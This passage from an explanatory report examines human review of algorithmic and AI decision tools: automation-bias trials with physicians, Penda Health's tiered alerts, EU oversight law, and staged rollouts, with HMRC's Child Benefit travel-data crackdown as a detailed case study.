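A reviewer who forms her own opinion before seeing the system's answer has something to compare it with. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), in which 199 people chose substitute ingredients for meals with an AI's help. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, and others had to wait for it or ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but didn't eliminate it. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a deployer that chooses an interface by asking staff which they prefer may pick the wrong one.

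A newer trial with doctors was less encouraging. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 American physicians written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering, and the other answered first and then revised. Physicians scored 75% before any AI advice. Those who saw the advice first scored 85%, and those who answered first ended at 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and the next steps, which matter most to a patient, the group that saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher.

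The trial doesn't refute the case for deciding first, because the AI was usually right (it scored about 90% alone) and the researchers planted no errors. People who stick to their own answers lose accuracy when the AI's advice is better than their own judgement. A deployer would accept that loss if judging independently helped people catch enough bad advice, but the trial was not designed to measure this.

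It did suggest that an AI asked for a second opinion may be influenced by the first, even when told to analyse the case independently. In a sample of cases where the physician answered first, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A deployer can avoid this by having the system finish its analysis before it receives the reviewer's answer.

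It is harder to have reviewers decide first when the system flags cases. If every case in a caseworker's queue is flagged, the caseworker knows the system's opinion as soon as a case arrives. Hiding the flag works only if the queue also contains unflagged cases, as the DWP's does for Universal Credit advances. At the imaginary agency, adding one unflagged case for every ten flagged ones would mean 1,140 more checks a month, which at 40 minutes each would occupy six or seven extra reviewers. The agency could also use these checks as its audit sample, so it wouldn't be paying only to hide the flags. A ward can't hide an alert this way, because the alert is meant to bring a nurse to a patient she might not otherwise have checked.

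### Confidence ratings and nudges

A system could instead flag the outputs that deserve suspicion. Qazi, Ali and colleagues, who ran the earlier trial of flawed ChatGPT advice, tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). They recruited 72 physicians with AI training to diagnose six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. In three cases, the advice contained a deliberate, clinically significant error. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard benchmark, and a numerical rating and a red, amber or green light for each piece of advice. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families.

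The physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half the 14-point gap between good and flawed advice in the earlier trial, although the trials used different models, so the comparison is loose. The interval also includes a trivial effect. The physicians received both cues together, so nobody can tell which one helped. The higher average could come from rejecting bad advice more often or from trusting good advice more.

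The three models behind the colour-coded light may easily spot an error that a researcher inserts on purpose, but they may miss one that a model makes by itself, since similar models may share it. If all three missed it, the physician would see a green light beside wrong advice and might check the advice less carefully than if there had been no light. The trial supports using independent ratings, but a deployer would need to test them on the system's natural mistakes.

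A benefit agency or hospital could offer a simpler cue by showing the PPV for the flag's score band. "One in four flags like this is right" is more useful to a caseworker than a raw score of 62. Showing everyone the overall PPV of 14% could backfire, because it doesn't help them tell one flag from another and mainly confirms that most flags are false.

### Planted cases and second readers

To find out whether reviewers catch errors, a deployer can mix cases with known answers into their work. Airports do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. If the imaginary agency made 1% of its queue invented false flags, it would plant 114 a month. If reviewers cleared 70% of the first hundred, the true rate at which they clear false flags would probably lie between 60% and 78%. Estimating an individual reviewer's rate as precisely would take well over a year, because each reviewer would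 see only five or six planted cases a month.

The planted cases must be as hard as the real ones. Workers in Beck and colleagues' study caught far more of the simple slips than of the subtler errors, so a test full of obvious mistakes would make the review look much safer than it is. The agency must also make sure that no planted case results in a letter to a claimant. On a ward, fake alerts would take nurses away from real patients, so a hospital should use such alerts only in training sessions.

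Planted errors are easier to defend as a way to measure how well reviewers catch errors than as a way to keep them alert. Radiologists in Evans and colleagues' hospital study missed far fewer cancers when cancers were common, but a few test cases barely change how common errors are. Early errors also didn't make the workers in Beck and colleagues' study more careful.

Adding a second reader costs more but directly reduces errors. The agency could require two people to uphold a flag before it takes an adverse action. The second reader would review only the 4,460 flags that the first upheld, which adds 39% to the work. If each reader independently clears 70% of the false flags, wrongful actions fall from 2,940 to 882, while the agency still catches 1,444 of the 1,600 flagged wrong claims.

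Assuming that the two readers err independently is optimistic. Suppose a fifth of the false flags (1,960) are so misleading that every reviewer upholds them, and each reviewer upholds only 12.5% of the others. The first reader still upholds 2,940 false flags, but the second now removes only about 860 of these, so about 2,080 households wrongly lose money. Similarly, in the ProPublica case, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal of the blood test on the grounds that the patient had no documented history of the deficiency the test was meant to find. Only a reviewer from outside the company reversed it.

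A deployer should choose a second reader who is likely to make different mistakes, perhaps from another team or with different expertise, and shouldn't show her the first reader's verdict. It can also reserve second reading for the decisions that would do the most damage if wrong.

### Tiered alerts in Nairobi

Reviewers have more time for serious alerts if minor ones don't interrupt them. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya, designed AI Consult this way. The tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes during a visit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes its three alert levels. Green is a tick that needs no response. Yellow is a bell that the clinician may open or ignore. Red is a pop-up for safety-critical problems, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though they can reject the advice.

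Setting the levels took many revisions. Early versions raised red alerts whenever part of a patient's history was missing, which would have required more note-taking than the clinics could manage. When advice arrived only as the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, the clinician had often already explained the plan and felt awkward about changing it, so Penda moved the checks earlier. It added the green tick because, without one, clinicians kept waiting in case an alert was coming. The tick saves time, but it gives an explicit all-clear where there used to be no signal, which could make omission errors more likely.

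Penda gave the tool to a random half of its clinicians, and Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

The pop-ups didn't achieve this alone. In the first month, clinicians who saw the red alerts left almost as many problems unresolved as colleagues whose alerts the software logged but didn't show. Penda then appointed clinicians at each site to coach the others, and showed each clinician how often they left a visit "in red" compared with their peers. The share of visits left in red then fell substantially. The share that produced a red alert at all also fell, from 45% to 35%, which suggests that clinicians learned to avoid the problems, although 35% is still a lot of visits to interrupt.

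Coaching people to clear red alerts makes sense only if the alerts are sound. Penda had reviewed its alerts and judged that most of them were. A benefit agency whose flags are correct 14% of the time would be training caseworkers to harm claimants if it ranked them by how often they agreed with the flags. It should instead measure whether they reached the right answer.

A later randomised trial of the same tool, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), measured patient outcomes. It assigned 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and analysed 9,347 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence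 interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial found no clear benefit, though a modest one is possible. It also found no sign of harm, but it was too small to detect rare harms.

The notes did improve, and expert reviewers were more likely to approve of the diagnosis, treatment plan and thoroughness of the record when the clinician had the tool. This makes the earlier study harder to interpret, because its physicians also judged care from the notes, and fuller notes can make the same care look better.

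Agweyu and colleagues also had a panel examine 1,000 red alerts. The panel rated 92% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought the clinicians' response was justified in only 28% of cases. Since most of the advice was good, the main failure was presumably disuse, and remedies that make people more sceptical would have made it worse. Penda had used incentives to promote uptake in the earlier rollout but added none during the trial, which may partly explain the disuse.

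### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the builders of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Another article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

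The EU has postponed these duties, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, including public authorities' decisions to grant, reduce or withdraw essential benefits. They will apply from August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Awareness is a weak requirement, given how many errors the trained physicians missed in Qazi and colleagues' first trial. The duty to provide "necessary support" might cover staffing, but the Act sets no minimum time per case. It requires two people to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, with some exceptions. A purely rule-based system like PxDx might also fall outside the Act, whose definition of AI excludes software that only executes rules written by people.

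Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article applies whatever technique is used. It has exceptions, including for decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. A deployer might hope to avoid the article by having an employee approve each output.

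The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay loans, argued that it merely supplied a score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to give someone a contract. The same reasoning could apply to an insurer or agency whose staff nearly always follow the system's output. It is less clear whether the judgment covers a flag that only prompts a request for documents. Britain has since rewritten its version of Article 22, and the test under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 is whether there was "meaningful human involvement" in the decision.

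A review can pass these legal tests and still fail claimants. The imaginary agency's reviewers spend time on each file, have the authority to clear flags and clear 61% of them. A court would probably call this review meaningful, even though two thirds of the agency's adverse actions are wrongful.

### Whether oversight rules legitimise bad systems

The legal scholar Ben Green thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued that people can't reliably do what the policies expect, because they defer to bad advice and override good advice. He argued that the promise of oversight still makes it easier for governments to adopt systems they could not otherwise defend, because an agency can answer every complaint about errors by pointing to the person who checks the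 output.

Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before using a system, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could then examine and reject the plan.

Cigna's system partly fits his argument. Without a doctor's signature, a mismatch between two codes could hardly have passed for a medical judgement. But the lawsuit also suggests a reply. The patients can complain that a review was missing because Cigna promised one in its own requirements, and their surviving legal claims rest partly on that promise. If Cigna had been free to deny insurance claims by software alone, the patients would have had less to sue over.

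Human review can also do a lot of good without being reliable. At the imaginary agency, reviewers spare 6,860 entitled households a month. Abolishing the review while keeping the system would be much worse, as the MiDAS accusations in Michigan showed. Green could accept all this, since he objects to treating review as sufficient and doesn't propose automatic decisions. The disagreement is about what an agency would do if nobody accepted human review as a defence. The rules are protecting a bad practice if the agency would improve or abandon the system, but they are reducing the damage if it would use the system anyway. That probably varies between agencies, but the demand for evidence is reasonable either way, and planted cases or an audit sample would supply some.

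### Who takes the blame

A reviewer who approves a wrongful action may also take the blame for it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared the human operator of an automated system to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argued that the nearest operator can absorb the blame and protect the system and the organisation behind it, despite having had little control over what happened. Her examples include the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France flight 447, where attention focused more on the operators' mistakes than on the systems that had confused them.

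Relieving reviewers of all responsibility would create a different problem, because a caseworker who will never have to explain a decision has less reason to read the file. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students in a simulated flight task made fewer automation errors when they expected to justify their overall performance or their accuracy. Deployers therefore have grounds for holding reviewers to account, but only if the reviewers could have made a better decision.

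In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how much choice people need before they feel responsible. They had 274 online participants supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI disabled the actions it classed as unsafe and left six, four, two or one to choose from. Participants had up to seven seconds to pick an action or reject them all. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash.

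Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than the others, and also felt that they had known less and contributed less to it. There was no significant difference between having two, four and six actions. According to the study's abstract, participants' views of the AI's responsibility didn't change, but the results show a difference between those with one action and those with six. Views of the developer's responsibility stayed the same.

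Participants also made better decisions when the AI left them only one action, because in the first nine emergencies that action was the correct one. Cutting the choice from six actions to two did not significantly improve their decisions. Restricting participants therefore made the drone safer only when it left them no real choice. They could always reject every action, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. A caseworker with a "confirm" button and a theoretical right to refuse may be in much the same position.

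The experiment measured how responsible people felt, whereas Elish was concerned with how others blame them. A reviewer may feel that she had no choice and still lose her job. But Faas and colleagues give deployers reason to distrust very restrictive designs, which may improve results while removing the responsible person whom the law is meant to keep in the process. If decisions are better when the reviewer has no choice, the deployer should defend the software as an automated system and answer for its errors.

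Time limits also restrict reviewers. A caseworker who gets 13 minutes for a 40-minute check can't reasonably be held responsible for every false flag she upholds, because she didn't have time to examine most of them properly. The manager who set the threshold and the number of staff did have a choice. Recording the time available for each case, along with the reviewer's decision, would let an investigator see whether to question the caseworker or the manager when a household wrongly loses its money.

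## Widening a pilot without losing its safeguards

A review that works in a pilot can fail when the deployer widens the pilot. More cases arrive, less experienced staff take over, and someone drops a check to save time. Deployers therefore usually widen a pilot in stages.

### What each stage can show

The cautious sequence has four stages. It starts with the silent mode described earlier. In the pilot that follows, staff act on the flags for a small number of cases, with every check in place. A capped expansion then brings in ordinary staff and more sites but limits the number of new cases each week. Finally, general use removes that limit.

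Running a system silently, with no alerts or letters sent, harms nobody and shows how many flags to expect and how many will be false. But it can't test whether a nurse will answer an alert or a claimant will understand a letter.

A pilot can show both, but its results depend on the staff and the checks as well as the software. If the deployer later changes one of these, the pilot no longer describes what it is running. Pilots are also too small to rule out rare harms. If a harm never occurs in *n* cases, its true rate *p* could still be as high as the value that solves

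$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{or } p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

with 95% confidence. A pilot of 3,000 claims in which nobody was evicted is compatible with one eviction per 1,000 claims, which would mean 75 evictions if the agency went on to check 75,000.

A capped expansion tests the system under ordinary conditions while limiting how many people a mistake can affect before anyone notices it. That number is roughly the weekly intake multiplied by the number of weeks it takes to learn how a case turned out. An agency that opens 50 cases a week and waits eight weeks for results will have exposed 400 people before the first results arrive, and one that opens 5,000 a week will have exposed 40,000. The deployer should therefore raise the cap only after results from the earlier cases have come in. If it also chooses at random which wards or offices start first, those still waiting can serve as a comparison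 group.

Only general use involves enough cases to reveal very rare harms, but by then there is no group without the system for comparison unless the deployer keeps one.

### The Child Benefit pilot

Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), recently widened a system in a way that undid much of what its pilot had tested. The fullest account is *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, the country's public spending watchdog. The system used data matching, not machine learning.

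HMRC pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants generally have to live in the UK, but after a baby's birth HMRC may have no contact with the family until the child is 16. Some families move abroad and keep receiving the money. To find them, HMRC arranged to check its claimants against the Home Office's records of airline passengers. These records show who intended to travel, so they include people who cancelled or missed their flights. The Home Office warned HMRC that the data was enough to start an enquiry but not to establish where someone lived.

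The law that allowed the data sharing required a pilot, which ran from March to December 2024. HMRC sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants, and the Home Office returned 4,262 who appeared to have been out of the country for more than 12 weeks. HMRC removed 79 for simple reasons, such as the claimant's death. Experienced staff then checked Pay As You Earn (PAYE) payroll tax records and removed another 527 people who seemed to have kept working in Britain.

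That left 3,656 enquiries. HMRC immediately suspended each family's payments and asked for evidence that they lived in the UK. It judged 61% of these claimants ineligible, compared with about 50% in its other Child Benefit checks, and estimated that the pilot had prevented £15 million in incorrect payments. It expected the full programme to save £14 for every £1 spent, whereas the government usually looks for at least £3.

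The random sample let HMRC estimate what a national programme would find. The pilot found 2,245 ineligible claimants in 200,000, or 1.1%. At that rate, there would be about 77,000 in 6.9 million. HMRC planned on finding 75,000 over five years.

But the pilot also suspended payments to 1,411 families whom HMRC later found eligible. It did very well on the performance figures HMRC monitored, which covered suspected fraud, confirmed fraud and losses prevented. Those figures did not cover how claimants experienced the process, although learning this was one of the pilot's stated aims.

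### What HMRC changed

HMRC had planned to run the wider programme with staff from its tax credits work, who knew how to investigate claims, but they weren't available in time, so it used temporary staff. Reading payroll records takes some judgement, since a payment might be a pension or come from an employer abroad, and HMRC thought the temporary staff couldn't make that judgement. At a workshop in May 2025, operational staff, analysts and policy officials moved the payroll check to the end of the enquiry, after the suspension.

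The workshop also changed the letter for people who had travelled to the European Economic Area (the EU and three neighbouring countries). Under the Brexit withdrawal agreement, some families keep their entitlement after moving there, and the pilot had shown that HMRC needed more information to identify them. The new letter had 14 pages and more than 70 questions. HMRC sent it to everyone who had flown to these countries, whatever their nationality, without first testing it on claimants or consulting its customer service specialists. HMRC believes most of the claimants it contacted received this version.

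The other main change was unplanned. The pilot had looked for absences in the previous 12 months, but the data for the rollout went back five years, so some families came under suspicion for absences that had ended before their child was born. HMRC noticed the longer period only after the rollout had begun, because the proportion of claimants the Home Office matched looked about the same as before.

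| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, August 2025 | Restart, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll check | Before any enquiry | At the end of the enquiry | Before any enquiry |
| Travel data | Flights, past 12 months | Flights, past five years | Flights, ferries and Channel Tunnel trains |
| Payments | Immediate suspension | Immediate suspension | At least a month to reply before suspension |
| Questions in the first letter | 14 | 73 for travellers to Europe, 18 for others | 15 |
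| New enquiries | 3,656 in total | Up to 5,240 a week | 50 a week at first |

A cross-government board had to recommend the data sharing before it could become permanent. HMRC presented the pilot to the board in April 2025 and asked for approval in June, without mentioning what the workshop had decided in between. HMRC considered the payroll check an internal matter outside the board's remit, and no rule required it to report changes made after the pilot. But the board was relying on results that HMRC had obtained with a safeguard HMRC had since decided to move.

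Tomlinson (2026) said in *Child Benefit*, the government's reply to a parliamentary question, that HMRC had removed the check to streamline the process, but HMRC told the National Audit Office that staffing was the main reason. Both reasons could be true, but people told only the first would not have known that the programme lacked the staff it needed.

### Five thousand enquiries a week

The rollout began slowly, with 200 to 400 new enquiries a week. HMRC could have treated this as a capped expansion, but it didn't wait for the results. By the week of 8 September 2025 it had opened about 2,000 enquiries, and about 1,750 of them were still open. It opened 1,438 more the following week and had reached 4,000 a week by early October.

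From early October, calls from claimants rose faster than the number of open enquiries, and by the middle of the month HMRC knew it had to act. Yet it opened 5,240 enquiries in the week beginning 20 October, its busiest week. From that week onwards, it suspended payments to more than 5,500 families.

HMRC's child benefit crackdown made parents who had never moved abroad prove that they lived in the UK. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* describes one woman who never boarded her flight because her child had a seizure at the departure gate, and another who missed a trip to Portugal because she was in intensive care with sepsis. Northern Ireland had a particular problem because people there often fly out from Belfast and come home through Dublin, crossing a land border where nobody records them. Of the 826 claimants in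 Northern Ireland whom HMRC investigated, 744 were eligible.

Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, told MPs that the pilot had probably included only 140 cases from Northern Ireland, which may have been too few to reveal the problem (Dunton, 2026, *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*). His explanation is doubtful. If nine in ten of those 140 people had been eligible, as in the rollout, that would have been 126 people, when the pilot's overall rate would have predicted about 65. Chance can't explain a gap that large, and anyone who had separated the results by region would have seen it. The problem may have been smaller in the pilot, which used only one year of travel data. The payroll check may also have hidden it by removing many of the wrongly flagged people before anyone opened an enquiry. When HMRC moved the check, it exposed faults in the travel data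 that the check had hidden.

HMRC says that a member of staff using guidance, not an automated system, made each decision to suspend these payments. But once the payroll check had been removed, that person had little evidence beyond the travel record that had produced the flag.

### The pause and the repairs

HMRC stopped opening new enquiries at the end of October and turned to the 23,794 it had already begun. It trained the temporary staff to do a simpler version of the payroll check, and by mid-November this had restored payments to 5,327 families. The government's own records listed these people as working in Britain, and temporary staff could evidently identify them after all, at least with the simpler check.

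HMRC also apologised, set up a dedicated telephone team, let claimants confirm their eligibility by phone without sending documents, and gave them four more weeks to reply. It backdated payments for those it found eligible. It had finished 76% of the enquiries that ended in the claimant's favour by mid-November, and 93% by the end of December. It couldn't tell the auditor how long the average family had waited for its money.

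Between August 2025 and February 2026, HMRC handled more than 22,500 calls about the rollout, almost one for each enquiry. Answering them took up much, or perhaps more than all, of any time HMRC saved by postponing the payroll check.

By April 2026 HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, an average of £63. HMRC cited the low total and the low number of complaints as evidence of claimants' experience. But the total is a poor measure of how much harm the suspensions did, because HMRC offered compensation only to people who could show financial loss or distress. A parent who had just spent a month collecting bank statements and school letters may also not have wanted to make another case to the same office.

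### How many of the flags were wrong

At different times, the public heard that HMRC had been wrong about 63%, 71% or 59% of the families. In mid-November 2025, HMRC told the Cabinet Office that it still expected about 64% of cases to prove ineligible, according to an internal report that The Detail obtained. These figures differ mainly because people counted on different dates and treated unfinished cases differently.

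| Date of count | Eligible | Ineligible | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of December 2025, as first reported | 17,048 | 1,109 | about 5,600 |
| End of December 2025, as corrected | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| February 2026 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 500 |
| April 2026, National Audit Office | 14,156 | 9,010 | 628 |
| July 2026 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 |

The 71% comes from the top row. The number of ineligible claimants that fits the other totals is 1,109. Some reports give it as 1,019, or 4.3%, probably because somebody swapped two digits.

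HMRC later found that its early figures had wrongly included cases that it had assessed but never opened, according to a summary of its letter to MPs in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). Corrected figures in a letter from HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), show that at the end of December HMRC had confirmed only 54% of the families as eligible and 42% of the cases were still open.

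Of the cases still open, HMRC found about 8,600 claimants ineligible in January and February and only about 900 eligible. The ineligible share of closed cases rose from 8% to 41%, then settled at 39% in July. The National Audit Office's figures of 38% ineligible and 59% eligible are shares of all 23,794 enquiries in April, when 3% were unresolved. Its count of ineligible claimants is lower than HMRC's mainly because HMRC had reopened about 500 cases after claimants asked it to reconsider, and the audit office treated these as unresolved. The audit office's press release gives the number of eligible claimants who lost payments as "over 8000", which apparently leaves out the 5,327 whom the payroll check cleared, although they had lost payments too.

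The outcomes of cases changed so sharply because of the people who never replied. An eligible parent who needs the money tends to answer quickly, while someone who has moved to Spain may never see the letter. HMRC stopped paying people who didn't respond. Dunton reports that in January HMRC described the remaining open cases as customers who had not answered any contact and whom it deemed to have left the country. So most of the 9,300 "ineligible" claimants are probably people who never replied, although HMRC hasn't published the number.

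Silence is reasonable evidence that someone has gone, especially after several letters and calls, but it is weaker evidence when the letter has 14 pages and 70 questions, which some eligible people won't manage to answer. Suppose 8,000 of the 9,300 never replied. If one in ten of them was eligible, HMRC wrongly ended 800 families' benefit, and the true ineligible share was 36%. If one in four was eligible, the share was 31%. HMRC could estimate how many were eligible by tracing a random sample of a few hundred people who never replied.

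Some people who had left the country may also have wrongly kept their benefit once HMRC accepted assurances by telephone. HMRC thinks this change is why the ineligible share was lower in the rollout than in the pilot, where it was 54% on the auditor's comparable measure. The auditor agrees that the change probably made eligibility easier to confirm. The five-year window may also have lowered the share by including more people who had been away and come back.

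Moving the payroll check can't explain that fall by itself, because the auditor's measure counts everyone the check cleared, whether before or after an enquiry. The move changed how many families lost money while HMRC investigated. Checking first, even with the simpler test, would have spared 5,327 of them.

### HMRC's defence and the auditor's view

HMRC accepts that it made mistakes but says it corrected them quickly. A spokesperson quoted in *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud* (Dunton, 2026) said the work had stopped thousands of people claiming incorrectly and protected tens of millions of pounds. The auditor confirms that HMRC made its changes within two to four weeks of problems emerging. HMRC puts the savings from the first rollout at £60 million. This is less than half the £128 million it had expected in the first year, mainly because it opened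 fewer enquiries than planned.

HMRC also had a serious argument for using travel data. The alternative it considered was to ask every family to reconfirm its eligibility from time to time. That would put a small burden on millions of people, and some eligible families would lose their benefit by failing to reply. HMRC expected targeted enquiries to trouble fewer than 1% of recipients. But its assessment described the effect on eligible families as a small administrative burden, which understates the harm of losing a regular payment without warning.

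HMRC could also have made nearly all the savings without suspending payments first. The savings come to about £6,300 per ineligible claim, presumably because an undetected claim could run for years. A family with two children receives about £45 a week at 2026 rates, so paying all 9,300 ineligible claimants for one more month while HMRC waited for replies would have cost roughly £1.8 million, or 3% of the £60 million in savings.

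Dunton (2025) reports in *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown* that Meg Hillier, who chairs Parliament's Treasury Committee, called the rollout "cavalier". The National Audit Office was gentler. It found that no single official was responsible for the programme, that staff made major decisions without enough scrutiny, and that nobody formally assessed the risks. But it said that HMRC should keep trying new approaches and "should not be deterred by this experience". It recommended that a department reassess the risks, costs and benefits whenever it can't get the staff it planned for.

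That recommendation is probably the most useful one for other deployers. The idea behind the programme was sound, and a payroll check by experienced staff made the programme tolerable. When those staff failed to arrive, HMRC could have limited enquiries to the number its few experienced people could check. Instead, it dropped the check and kept opening as many enquiries as before.

### The restart

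HMRC began opening enquiries again in March 2026, at no more than 50 a week. It put the payroll check back at the start and excluded people in Northern Ireland who had travelled to Ireland, and cases where the child was born after the absence. Claimants now had at least a month to reply before a suspension and another month before a final decision. A separate team checked every case, and staff phoned and texted claimants to find out whether they had understood the letter.

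The cap rose to 100 a week in the second half of April. Over the summer, HMRC ended this period of close supervision, which it called "hypercare". Marks reported that by 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650. He said almost half of the closed cases were ineligible, compared with 39% in the first rollout, and took this as a sign that the new process was working.

The two figures can't be compared yet, because most of the new cases were still open and the first rollout's rate changed from 8% to 41% as its slower cases closed. At 50 and then 100 a week, HMRC would have opened fewer than 2,000 enquiries by late July, so it must have gone well beyond 100 a week at some point, again before most results were in. The danger is much smaller this time, since families keep their payments while they gather evidence. But the number of people who lose their benefit after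 not replying will only become clear later.

Marks now expects the programme to save less than the £350 million the government announced in its 2024 budget. HMRC proposes to recover some of the difference by looking for absences over a longer period. This time the change is deliberate and includes a safeguard for families whose absence came before their claim. A small, capped trial of the longer period would show whether that safeguard is enough.

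### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam stopped Smart Check at the pilot stage. The machine-learning model scored welfare applications and flagged those that should go to an investigator. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw reconstructed the project in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025).

The city kept nationality, gender and age out of the model, but tests on past cases showed that it still wrongly flagged people from migrant backgrounds more often than others. The developers then gave some past cases more weight than others in the training data, which reduced the gap. In 2023 the city tried the corrected model for about three months on roughly 1,600 real applications. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. The model was also no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate,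 and the city abandoned it.

A pilot of 1,600 applications can give only a rough measure of bias. If the model flagged one in ten, there would be 160 flags, perhaps 80 in each of two groups, and an error rate of 50% among 80 flags has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. Some of the reversal could therefore have been chance. The city didn't have to settle that question, because a model that can't beat the existing method has no benefit to justify its risks. But abandoning the model left the choice with caseworkers, who may have biases of their own.

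Amsterdam checked whom its model wrongly flagged, while HMRC mainly looked at how much money its system saved. Amsterdam was also freer to stop, because HMRC had obtained extra funding based on interim results, before its pilot had finished, and the government had published the expected savings. Once a budget depends on a rollout, someone has to explain the shortfall if the rollout is delayed.

### American food stamps

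A change in federal funding is putting even more pressure on American states. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), commonly called food stamps, helps people on low incomes buy food. The federal government has always paid for the benefits, while states decide who qualifies and how much they get. Under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025, states with high error rates must start paying part of the cost of benefits from October 2027.

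| State's payment error rate | Share of benefit costs the state pays |
|---|---|
| Below 6% | None |
| 6% to just under 8% | 5% |
| 8% to just under 10% | 10% |
| 10% or more | 15% |

The national error rate in 2024 was 10.9%. A state that distributes $2 billion a year in benefits would owe $300 million at an error rate of 10%, but only $100 million at 7.9%. Some states are therefore buying AI tools to find mistakes before the money goes out.

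The timetable discourages careful staging. For most states, the error rate in the year that ended in September 2026 determines what they pay in the 2029 financial year, and they can choose to use it for 2028 too. If a state spent that year on silent running and a small pilot, the tool would have done almost nothing to reduce those payments.

SNAP has one advantage over most benefit systems, because states must re-examine a random sample of cases every month, and federal officials recheck some of them. A state that introduces a tool county by county could enlarge this sample to see whether errors fall faster in the counties where staff have the tool. The error rate covers underpayments as well as overpayments, so states also have a reason to find people who are getting too little.

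A state's error rate covers only people who receive benefits. A separate measure tracks wrongful refusals and terminations, but it doesn't affect what the state pays. If a tool flags a complicated application and the caseworker asks for so many documents that the family gives up, the state's error rate may improve, because complicated cases are the most likely to contain mistakes. A state should therefore track refusals and closures for missing paperwork from the first day of its pilot, and shouldn't widen the tool's use if they rise without a good explanation.

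### The Universal Credit live test

The DWP's trial of a machine-learning model for choosing which Universal Credit claims to review is a limited live test. Such a test can show fairly quickly whether the model chooses better than the existing method. Suppose the department reviewed 1,000 claims picked by the model and 1,000 picked in the usual way, without telling reviewers which were which. If reviewers found errors in 26% of the model's picks and 21% of the others, the true improvement would probably be between one and nine percentage points. The department would learn much less about how the model treats smaller groups of claimants, because 1,000 reviews might include only a few dozen people from each.

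The department should also decide in advance how to count people who don't reply. If it records them all as errors, a model that picks claimants who struggle with letters, such as people who are ill or read English poorly, will look good at finding incorrect payments. The same will happen if the department adopts HMRC's method. The National Audit Office reports that the DWP is considering using the Home Office's travel data to check its benefits, and that HMRC has told it what went wrong.

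## Detecting harm after launch

Once a system is in general use, the figures a deployer gets without looking for them can seem reassuring even while the system is hurting people. These include how many wrong claims its staff found, how many people appealed and how often reviewers cleared a flag.

### Wrong claims that nobody looks for

An agency investigates the claims its system flags, so it rarely learns about the wrong claims the system misses. Suppose the imaginary benefit agency's system usually catches 1,600 wrong claims a month, and one month it catches 800. There may be half as many wrong claims, or the system may have become half as good at catching them.

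| | Half as many wrong claims | Half the sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 10,700 | 10,600 |
| Wrong claims among the flags | 800 | 800 |
| Wrong claims in total | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Wrong claims missed | 200 | 1,200 |

The agency sees only the first two rows, which are nearly the same in both cases. It would have to check some unflagged claims to find out which explanation is true.

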